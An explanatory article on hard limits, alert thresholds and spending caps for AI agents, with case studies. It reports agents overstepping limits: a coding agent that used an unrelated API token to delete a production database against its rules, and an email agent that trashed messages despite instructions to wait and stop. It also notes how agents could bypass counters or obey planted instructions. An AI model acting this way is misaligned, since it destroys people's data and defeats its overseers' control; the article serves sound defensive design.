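# Hard limits and alert thresholds for the actions of AI agents

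## How a hard limit differs from an alert

Hard limits and alert thresholds are two ways to control an automated system that acts faster than its supervisors can follow. Both rely on a count of the system's actions. A hard limit blocks the next action once the count reaches it, while an alert threshold sends somebody a warning when the count passes it and lets the actions continue. Trading firms use both on the software that sends their orders, and network engineers use both against infected computers. The same choice has come up for AI agents since language models began to operate other software.

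An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) with tools that let it act on other systems. The tools may be a web browser, a program that runs code, a database, or an outside service for mail or payments. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes an agent's work as a loop: the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the record of what has happened, repeating until the goal is reached, a budget runs out or the model refuses. A tool call is one request in this loop. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software reads that text and performs the operation. A control can therefore be placed between the model's request and the software that carries it out.

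Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its customer records by merging duplicates, correcting postcodes and filling in telephone numbers. The agent has a tool that changes one record per call, and on most days it changes a few hundred records. One day it misreads a column, writes a script that calls the tool in a loop, and starts putting wrong addresses into 50 records a second.

With a hard limit of 1,000 record changes an hour, the software behind the tool refuses the 1,001st change, and neither the agent nor the user who started the job can override it. With an alert threshold of 500, an engineer gets a message at the 500th change, but the 501st still goes through. An overridable limit falls between the two. The software holds the 1,001st change and asks the user to confirm it, and the work resumes when the user does. How well this works depends on whether the user reads the question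 before clicking.

A limit has a unit, a window and a scope as well as a number. The unit is what is counted, such as calls, records, machines contacted or dollars. A limit of 1,000 calls is the same as a limit of 1,000 records only if each call changes one record. The window is the period after which the count resets. The scope is whose actions are counted together, such as those of one session, one agent, one account or the whole organisation. If a company runs twenty sessions at once, a limit of 1,000 changes per session allows 20,000 changes in total.

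### The enforcement point

A hard limit needs an enforcement point, which is a component outside the model that can block actions. In the example, it is the service that receives the tool calls and holds the database password. The agent must be unable to alter or bypass the enforcement point, which must allow or block each action before it takes effect.

The first two conditions are more than fifty years old. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed that a malicious user already had an account and could write any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor had to be tamper proof, the system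 had to invoke it every time, and it had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson argued that nobody has grounds to certify a system without establishing that the monitor works in all cases. His counterexample was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

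The same conditions identify the same weak spots when the agent takes the place of the malicious user. If the agent can also run shell commands and read a file containing the database password, it can write to the database directly while the counter stays at zero. If the limit is a line in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can change the limit. The condition on size is easier to meet with a limit that counts, because comparing a counter with 1,000 takes a few lines of code, which a person can check in an afternoon. A component that judges whether each new address is plausible is much harder to check.

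A hard limit must decide before the action takes effect, but some working systems relax this requirement for speed. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes the limiter that Cloudflare runs in front of its customers' websites. Its servers count requests in the background to avoid slowing visitors down. Once a count passes the threshold, the servers in that data centre receive a signal to start blocking, but requests that arrive in the meantime get through. These extra requests hardly matter in a flood of web traffic, but a limiter on an agent's deletions that worked this way would let some deletions through after the limit was reached.

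Simultaneous actions can also exceed a limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and two copies of an agent both read the counter at 999. If both act before either updates the counter, the total reaches 1,001. Reading the counter and raising it must therefore be one indivisible step. Desgats cites the lack of such a step in Cloudflare's data store as one reason for rejecting an otherwise attractive counting method.

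A company could write "never change more than 1,000 records an hour" into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any task, but that instruction would not be a hard limit. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests other software for security holes. Their paper, *Agentic Security*, calls such an instruction "a request, not a control" and gives three reasons it fails. A model samples its output at random, so it sometimes departs from an instruction it usually follows. Its working memory is finite, and the material it reads may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

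The second failure is especially serious for a limit that depends on counting. In their worked example, a model with room for 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) keeps 12,000 for its standing instructions and uses 28,000 on each phase of a job, so early phases start to drop out before the seventh is over. The instruction stays in place, but the agent loses the record of how much it has already done and can't tell how close it is to the limit.

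Noumi and colleagues describe the difference as one of probability. If software outside the model checks every proposed call and executes only those that pass, the chance that an executed call breaks the rule is zero. This holds for every possible model, even one that an attacker fully controls, because the model can still only propose calls. With a prompt alone, the chance is at least as high as the success rate of planted instructions. The zero is deduced rather than measured, and it assumes that the checking code is correct and that calls cannot be executed by any other route, as Anderson's conditions require.

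Their own checking component handles each request in a fixed sequence. It logs the request, refuses it if the target is outside the authorised scope, refuses it if the session has used up its time, and rejects arguments that conceal a second target. It then runs the tool under a deadline, adds the time spent to the session's total and logs the result. The deadline is the cap for one call or the time left in the session, whichever is smaller. A cap per call would not limit the session's total time by itself, because *n* calls of up to β minutes each can take *n*β minutes together. In their configuration, one run of the database-probing tool may take up to 30 minutes, and all tools together may take up to 60 minutes per session.

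Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking, but still lists its weights and system prompt among the parts on which security depends. Noumi and colleagues exclude every model from that list. Their stricter view is correct for a numerical limit, because a counter outside the model works the same way whatever the weights contain.

### What a monitor can guarantee

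Anderson described the properties an enforcement point must have, and Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what one can enforce. The paper considers every mechanism that watches a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can use only the program's past steps and the proposed one, not what the program will do later or might have done instead.

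Schneider derived from this that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. A policy is a safety property exactly when every execution that breaks it does so at an identifiable step, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "Never more than N changes" qualifies because change N + 1 breaks it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can alter the fact that N + 1 changes took place. "The agent eventually corrects every record it damaged" does not qualify, because the agent might always correct the remaining records later. A monitor that sees only the steps so far can therefore never detect a violation of that policy, so it has no point at which to intervene.

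A simple monitor can enforce a limit of "never more than N" changes. It starts in state 0 and moves up one state with each proposed change. If the program proposes another change when the monitor is in state N, the monitor has no state to move to and the program is stopped. Schneider's first example is a two-state monitor that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Some agent platforms now offer limits of this kind, which depend on what the agent did earlier.

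Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time still passes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. For example, a rule that no login may follow within three time units of a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can refuse the login that would break it. A rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units is not enforceable, because the step that breaks it is the fourth tick after the request, which the monitor cannot prevent.

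A limit of 1,000 changes an hour is like the login rule, because it refers to time but only a change can break it. A promise that an engineer will respond to each alert within twelve minutes is like the delivery rule, and no software can guarantee it. The closest software can come is to stop the agent after twelve minutes without an answer, which is a hard limit on how long the agent may run unattended. Basin and colleagues write that when the mechanism can only observe an action, it can detect a violation but not prevent it. Choosing an alert over a hard limit means that the system only detects violations, even those it could have prevented by refusing the action.

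A hard limit guarantees only the count, so the definition of what counts matters a lot. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that a rule about sending has to include them all. Similarly, a customer record can change through the update tool, a bulk import, a merge of two duplicates, or a deletion that also removes dependent entries. A counter attached only to the update tool limits only the changes made through that tool.

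### Windows and buckets

Three methods of counting over time are in common use, and they differ in how many actions they let through in the worst case.

The fixed window is the simplest rate limit. The system keeps one counter, raises it with each action, refuses actions once it reaches the limit, N, and resets it to zero when the next period begins. Its weakness is that a client can use up the limits of two windows around a reset. The documentation of PyCurb, a rate-limiting library, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute. A client sends 100 requests at 59.999 seconds and 100 more at 60.001 seconds, and all 200 get through in about two milliseconds without breaking the rule. A stretch of time no longer than the window can overlap at most two windows, so the worst case is 2N. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a similar library called limits, describes windows that open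 when the first request arrives instead of following the clock. The boundary is still a weakness, because if one request opens the window, 99 arrive just before it closes and 100 more arrive just after, 199 get through at almost the same moment.

A sliding window instead covers the hour leading up to the present. In its exact form, the system stores the time of every action and, before allowing a new one, counts the actions in the last hour. If there are already N, it blocks the new action. No one-hour period can then contain more than N actions, whenever it begins. Desgats rejected this method for Cloudflare because storing and reading so many timestamps would have taken too many resources across millions of websites. An agent limited to 1,000 actions an hour needs only 1,000 timestamps, which take up a few kilobytes, so this objection doesn't apply to most agents.

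Cloudflare chose an approximation that stores two request counts, one for the current period and one for the previous period. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client sent 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and the next request would exceed the limit. Cloudflare found that the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003 per cent of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources.

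Those sources were ordinary web traffic, though. The method assumes that requests in the previous minute came at an even pace, and a client can exploit this by bunching them. If a client sends 50 requests in the last second of one minute and spreads 48 more evenly over the first 58 seconds of the next, the estimate never exceeds 50, even though 98 requests arrive within 59 seconds. As a hard limit on an agent that may behave in any way, the approximation is little better than the fixed window, except that it prevents the second batch from arriving all at once.

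The token bucket deliberately allows bursts, up to a set size. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* defines it by a fill rate *r* and a capacity, here called *b*. Tokens enter the bucket at rate *r* until it holds *b*, and any further tokens overflow. An action of size *S* needs *S* tokens and removes them when it goes ahead. If the bucket holds fewer, the action does not conform.

At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and at most *rT* more arrive during the period. Each action of size one uses up a token and the bucket cannot go below empty, so at most *b + rT* actions can take place. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) requires internet traffic to stay within this bound "over all time periods", so there is no boundary between periods to exploit. A bucket of 1,000 that refills at 1,000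 an hour still allows 2,000 changes in one hour if it starts full. To keep every hour at or below 1,000, the bucket size and the hourly refill must add up to no more than 1,000, for instance a bucket of 200 that refills at 800 an hour.

The same document also includes a peak rate, which caps how fast a burst may go. Under its rules, the network should still carry traffic that exceeds the bound, but as ordinary traffic without the guarantee. The same arithmetic can therefore be used to trigger an alert, change the priority of the excess, or refuse it, and only refusal makes the limit hard.

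### The worst case under each control

The worst-case harm is the most damage possible if the agent does the worst that its limits and permissions allow. Under a hard limit it takes one multiplication. If at most N units can pass in a window, and the most damage that a single unit can do is *h*, then

harm in one window ≤ N × *h*.

This expression does not include the agent's speed, so an agent twice as fast reaches the limit in half the time but does no more damage before reaching it. The factor *h* matters as much as N. If the limit counts customer records, *h* is one spoiled record. But if it counts calls, and a single call can overwrite the whole table, then *h* is the whole table and a limit of a thousand calls does not protect it.

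With an alert the expression is different. Let A be the threshold, *v* the speed of the agent in units per second, and *d* the delay in seconds between the alert and the moment when somebody stops the agent. Then

harm = (A + *v* × *d*) × *h*.

The organisation chooses only the first term. It may not know *v* in advance, and *v* can rise whenever a faster model or a second copy of the agent goes into service, even if nobody changes the threshold. *d* depends on whether the engineer is awake, has a signal, believes the message and knows which switch to use. The alert puts no upper bound on *d*, so the harm is limited only by the number of records in the database.

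In the example the agent passes the threshold of 500 after ten seconds. The engineer reads the message, logs in, works out what is happening and stops the agent twelve minutes after the alert, which would be a creditable performance in most companies. Twelve minutes are 720 seconds, at 50 records a second:

500 + 50 × 720 = 36,500 records.

The response time, measured from the first wrong change to the last, is 730 seconds. With a limit of 1,000 changes an hour, the agent stops after 20 seconds, with 1,000 records spoiled. The total rises to 2,000 if the company uses a fixed window and a new hour begins during the twelve minutes. The engineer would have had to stop the agent within ten seconds of the alert to keep the damage to 1,000 records.

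An alert can stop a slow agent earlier than a hard limit would. If the agent changes one record a minute and the alert fires at 50 records, a person who takes twelve minutes to respond stops it at 62, far below any hourly limit that would leave room for the agent's normal work. An alert is adequate when people can respond quickly relative to the system's speed. A cap on the peak rate can make this possible because it bounds *v*. At one record a second, with the alert at 500 and the same twelve-minute response, the agent changes 1,220 records instead of 36,500.

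If the fault begins in the evening and nobody responds to the alert for eight hours, the script spoils 500 + 50 × 28,800 = 1,440,500 records with only the alert in place. The hourly limit reduces that to 8,000, which is still eight times the 1,000 the company had in mind, because the limit resets every hour. If nobody responded for a week, the script would spoil 168,000 records. A rate limit bounds the harm per hour, but like the alert, it doesn't bound the total, which depends on how long the fault runs before someone responds.

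One remedy is a stop that lasts until a person lifts it. If the agent changes 1,000 records in the first hour and reaches its limit, it makes no further changes until somebody has looked, so the damage stays at 1,000 records however long that takes. Limiters built for web traffic usually lack this feature. In Cloudflare's design, the end of each block is known as soon as it starts. Desgats mentions this as an advantage, and it suits website operators who want their visitors to return. Schneider's monitors, by contrast, terminate the program at the first attempted violation.

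A lasting stop takes effect only if the agent reaches the limit. If the hourly limit is above 900 records, an agent that spoils 900 an hour never reaches it and will have spoiled 7,200 after eight hours. A total limit for the whole task, say 2,000 records with no renewal, would prevent this. Schneider shows that monitors working in tandem enforce all of their policies at once, so a company can add a total limit to an hourly one without redesigning either.

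Stopping the agent in the middle of a job also leaves some records in the new format and the rest in the old. Noumi and colleagues reserve five to ten per cent of the session's budget so that an agent that has used up the rest can still report what it did not cover. The records agent could reserve a few calls for the same purpose.

### Why people miss alerts

The formula for the alert treats the delay *d* as random, but part of it is predictable. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who do not. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

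The same numbers describe an alert on agents. Of 10,000 sessions, one goes wrong, and the alert fires on it with a probability of 99 per cent, which contributes 0.99 true alerts on average. The other 9,999 sessions are in order, and the alert fires on 1 per cent of them, about 100. So

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098,

and roughly one alert in a hundred is true. For an alert on a count, the false ones need not come from any error in measurement. They come from large but legitimate jobs, such as a change of area code that really does affect 3,000 customers.

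Even an alert that caught every bad session would raise the share of true alerts only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. A substantial increase requires fewer false alarms. The false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one good session in 10,000, before half of the alerts were true. The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this increases the first term in the formula for harm and misses more of the sessions that go wrong slowly.

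Axelsson applied the argument to software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log entries a day, suffers two intrusions and has one security officer. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be true, and he expected the officer to stop paying attention long before the alarms became that unreliable. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, though he noted that nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

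He also cites old advice that burglars should attack an alarmed building during its normal hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. The records agent can unintentionally do the same, because its fault is most likely to appear during a busy stretch of legitimate work, when the engineer has already dismissed several messages that looked just like the one the fault triggers.

A hard limit set at the same number as the alert would interrupt the same hundred legitimate sessions, because the base rate is the same. Each interruption would be a false stop, a legitimate action refused because the agent had reached its limit. The alert and the limit differ in who is harmed when an engineer ignores them. An ignored alert lets the harm continue at full speed, while an ignored false stop leaves legitimate work unfinished, such as the correction of someone's area codes.

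Schneider observes that a stricter policy also enforces any looser one, and that the strictest policy forbids everything, so safety alone is never a reason to choose a larger N. The reason to choose a larger N is to avoid false stops. If organisations set N too low, the engineer has to lift many unnecessary stops for every one that mattered, and eventually starts lifting them without looking, which turns the hard limit into an overridable one.

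## The PocketOS deletion of 2026: one call, a whole database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent did it with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway already limited the number of requests a customer could send in an hour, but this limit did not prevent the deletion, which took only one request.

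The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. A login credential there did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. This required an API token, which works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains for his services. The agent sent Railway the token and a volumeDelete command with the volume's identifier. By Crane's account, this deleted the production data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

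The agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. Still, the rule did not prevent the deletion, and Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

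### Where Crane and Railway differ

Railway gave its account four days after the deletion, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the sequence of events. Railway's API, through which programs send commands to Railway, carried out the request exactly as it would have for a customer's deployment script.

The two accounts differ most on what survived. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer is back "with all their data". He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own, but he does not state outright which copy Railway restored.

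Crane confirmed the recovery in a post on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. The article describes the data as restored "apparently in full", a judgement that relies on the two companies' statements. Their accounts of the backups are compatible, because Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane could therefore have been mistaken about which backups still existed, even if he was right about which ones he could reach.

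Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane got in touch. By then the rental firms had been without three months of records for more than a day. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the firms could not identify them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, so the deletion did damage even though the data was recovered.

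They also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one was the widest kind, with access to the whole account. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* that predates the deletion describes a project token that worked in only one environment, so Crane was wrong about environments. He was right about operations, because the tokens on Railway's dashboard differed in where they worked, and there was no option for one that could edit domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

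Cooper and Abdelwahab both describe the agent's route as "legacy" and lacking the delay built into the dashboard. Customers had little reason to think of it as legacy, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the command among its ordinary examples that same month, with a warning that it would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost production data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) described finding two volumes attached to one database and deleting the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

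### Which controls would have stopped it

Railway's limit before the deletion was 1,000 requests an hour. Railway's *Public API* now lists limits of up to 10,000 requests an hour and 50 a second for customers on its Pro plan. Limits of this size protect Railway's servers from floods of traffic. Even a limit of one request a day would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because it took only one request.

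An alert would not have prevented the deletion either. Its threshold cannot be lower than one deletion, and one deletion was enough to erase the volume. Crane says he notified Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, but even an immediate response would have come too late.

A hard limit caps the loss at N × *h*, so if the largest loss a company can accept is H, N can be no larger than H ÷ *h*. When a single action can destroy more than H, H ÷ *h* is below one, and N, as a whole number, must be zero. A limit of zero volume deletions is the same as a token without deletion rights. With such a token, Railway's API would have rejected the agent's request, and Crane could still have deleted volumes himself through the dashboard.

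Railway's authentication guide recommends the narrowest token that is sufficient for the task. That advice would have only partly helped PocketOS. A project token for staging could not have reached the production volume. But a token for managing a live service's domains would probably have to work in production, and Railway lists no restriction on which operations a project token can perform there.

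Other companies have begun to restrict agents by operation. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced a ceiling on the privileges of agents that use its data platform. An administrator attaches the ceiling to an account or to particular users, and an operation goes through only if both the ceiling and the user's role permit it. A user can therefore keep the right to delete tables without extending it to an agent working for them. The ceiling applies only when an agent is active, so the platform must recognise the agent. The PocketOS agent sent an ordinary web request with a token meant for a person's command-line tool, and Railway's API had no basis for treating that request differently from one sent by a script.

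Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples are typing the volume's name, and approval by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that can send the volume's identifier can also send its name. Approval by text message can work if the agent has no access to the phone, though it is only an overridable limit.

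### Delayed deletion and separate backups

A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups and will reconsider how it presents the different kinds of token.

A delay reduces *h* without changing N. The agent can still delete the volume, but if somebody notices in time, the company loses a few hours of service instead of its data. A delay also makes an alert useful, because the warning arrives while the data can still be saved. The employee who answered antjanlaban said the dashboard worked this way, with Railway queuing the deletion and emailing the user a link to restore the volume. Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough. A company that rarely opened the data might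 not have noticed in time, since a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon.

The delay can inconvenience users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan complained that a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards the plan's storage, leaving no room for a replacement. An automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains that Railway preserves the data during the 48 hours but effectively freezes the volume, so its owner cannot attach it or browse its files.

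Delaying the removal of a volume also does not stop an agent from emptying the tables inside it. Only a backup protects against that, and the agent's token must not give access to it. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the API has a separate command for deleting a backup. A customer who wants protection from an agent with a powerful token therefore needs a copy in another account, or with another company, under a password that the agent cannot find. With a daily copy like this, PocketOS could have lost at most about a day of reservations, whatever the agent did on Railway. Railway's offsite backups were separate enough, but Crane could neither see nor restore them himself, so PocketOS spent more than 30 hours without its data.

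### Limiting the number of records changed

Most of the damage an agent can do to a database requires no disk access. An agent with permission to edit records can ruin all of them with one badly written statement. For this kind of damage, a company can set the limit in a better unit than calls.

Databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL group changes into transactions. Until a program commits a transaction, its changes are provisional and other users normally go on seeing the old values. The program can also roll the transaction back, which restores every record to its previous state. When a statement finishes, the database reports how many rows it affected. A limit on records changed uses these features in sequence:

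1. The enforcement point opens a transaction and runs the agent's statement.
2. It reads the number of affected rows.
3. It commits the transaction if the number is at most N, and rolls it back if the number is higher.

Suppose the agent that tidies customer records may make 60 calls a minute and change 500 rows per statement, in a table of 40,000 customers. It means to correct one customer's telephone number but leaves out the condition that selects the customer:

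```sql
UPDATE customers SET phone = '020 7946 0123';
```

This is one call out of 60, so it passes the call limit and every customer ends up with the same telephone number. Under the row limit, the database reports 40,000 affected rows, the enforcement point rolls the transaction back, and no customer's number changes. The database still has to make the changes and then undo them, and other programs may have to wait to edit those rows in the meantime.

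The enforcement point must control the transaction, because an agent that can send its own commit command can make changes permanent before anything has checked the row count. The agent can also stay within the limit by splitting the work. Eighty statements of 500 rows each cover the whole table, and at 60 calls a minute they take less than two minutes. Limiting the running total for the session prevents this. Some agent platforms now offer a similar cap on write actions per run.

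Some changes do not show up in the count. If the company has set up its database so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's bookings, the count includes only the customer's row. MySQL's TRUNCATE command, which empties a table, usually reports zero rows and commits automatically, so the count passes the check and the change can't be rolled back. The agent's database account should therefore lack the right to run such commands. In MySQL this is the DROP privilege, and withholding it is again a limit of zero.

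MySQL also has a simpler safeguard, safe-updates mode, which its developers intended for people who forget to specify which rows to change or delete. In this mode, the server refuses an UPDATE or DELETE statement unless it selects rows through an indexed column, such as a customer number, or sets a maximum number of rows. The telephone statement does neither, so the server would reject it before changing anything.

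The mode catches a common mistake with little effort, but it is not a hard limit, because it checks how a statement is written without counting the rows affected. For example, a statement that deletes bookings with a stated maximum of a million rows satisfies the rule and can empty the table. Any user can also switch the mode off for their own session with one command, and so can an agent that is free to write its own commands.

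Neither safeguard would have helped PocketOS. Both work inside the database software or on the connection to it, but the agent sent its request to Railway, which deleted the volume, the disk that stored the database. The database received no statement, so there were no affected rows to count and no transaction to roll back. To cover both routes, a company needs a row limit on the database connection and a separate control on the hosting account that stops agents from deleting any volumes, since zero is the only safe limit.

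### Many small deletions: the OpenClaw inbox

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent caused the kind of loss that a per-minute limit does reduce. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and had access to her email. The press reports all rest on her own posts and screenshots. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that she asked the agent to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved.

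The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier part of the session into a summary. Yue believes this step removed her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that, as a precaution, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

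A screenshot in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* shows the agent writing that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on a list to keep. Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, but the deletions continued. She could not halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a later message in which the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

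Yue was like an engineer who has received an alert and believes it, because she watched the deletions happen and knew at once that they were wrong. Her orders to stop went to the model as more text, and nothing outside the model acted on them, so her response time depended on how long it took her to reach the computer.

If she needed three minutes, a hard limit of ten messages a minute would have held the loss to between 30 and 40 messages instead of hundreds, depending on when each one-minute counting period began. The limit would have to count messages, not calls. The agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed" the emails, so a single call may have moved many of them, and a limit of ten calls a minute might have made little difference.

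A limit of zero would have suited this task as well. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access to the inbox. She could then have granted permission to move messages after seeing the suggestions, and the agent would have had to wait for her even if the compression had removed her instruction.

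## Spending limits: budgets that warn and budgets that stop

An agent can cost its owner a lot of money without deleting or changing anything, because providers charge for every token sent to the model and every token it generates. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software resends the record of the whole job each time, including the instructions, earlier steps and all tool results.

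Because each step resends the whole record, the cost of a job grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and input costs $5 per million tokens. Ten steps send 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens, which cost 55 cents. A hundred steps send 10.1 million tokens, which cost $50.50, about 92 times as much. Providers discount text they have recently processed, which lowers both costs.

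Retries increase spending in the same way. When a tool fails, the agent tries again, and the failed attempt stays in the record, so the next attempt costs more. If the tool is permanently broken, the agent may keep trying until something stops it. A limit on the number of calls controls this spending poorly, because *h*, the most that one call can cost, rises as the job goes on.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

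*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 cases in which agents ran over budget, drawn from public fault reports on GitHub. Khan searched the reports for 21 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. Searches for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" returned about 950 candidates. A language model filtered these for relevance, and Khan kept 76. A second search, by hand, added 33, and the final catalogue has 110 entries.

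Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, a framework's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

A second reader classified the entries without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That score is for sorting entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, and Khan warns that it depends on where one draws the line between an unfixed bug and a feature request.

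Khan also sorted all 110 entries by the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the software misreports or does not show | 22 |
| Context that keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data that multiplies costs | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Settings for the provider dropped without warning | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 |

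The second reader agreed only moderately with this sorting (kappa 0.44), so the counts are rough. The 22 entries about misreported costs matter for both alerts and hard limits, because neither works if the software miscounts spending.

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which accounts for most of the money lost in the catalogue's cases. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that compresses the agent's record to free up space. Summer Yue blamed the same kind of step for her agent's lost instruction. In another case, a component that only observed an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

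Maintainers often fixed these faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. Khan's choice of sample partly explains this, because a limit that works leaves no overrun to report.

The catalogue contains only failures, with no count of the agents that stayed within budget, so it can't show how often agents overspend or whether frameworks with hard limits do better than those without. It also leaves out false stops, so it can't show how much work the limits would have left unfinished. The number of entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but far more people were using agents by then.

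As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects, chosen without searching for budget problems, collected 3,461 reports and read 186 of them in full. Twelve of the projects had at least one relevant report. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside the main sample, but it doesn't measure what share of jobs go over budget.

### Settings at OpenAI and Anthropic

The model provider is a good place to enforce spending limits because every call an agent makes to the provider's model goes through it. The company's chosen setting determines whether the provider stops the agent.

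OpenAI's *Spend limits* covers both alerts and hard limits. A monthly figure becomes a hard limit only if the administrator also turns on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit". Anthropic lets customers divide their use into workspaces, for example one per team. Its *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* lists a workspace's monthly limit and email notification as separate settings.

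When a limit takes effect, the agent's software receives an error in place of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's guide give the following errors:

| Setting | Effect | Error | Whose spending counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Notification only | None | The organisation or one project |
| OpenAI hard limit, organisation | Requests fail | 429, `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` | All projects |
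| OpenAI hard limit, project | Requests fail | 429, `project_spend_limit_exceeded` | One project |
| Anthropic email notification | Notification only | None | One workspace |
| Anthropic cap for the customer's tier | Requests fail | 429, `rate_limit_error` | The organisation |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail | 400, `invalid_request_error` | The organisation or one workspace |

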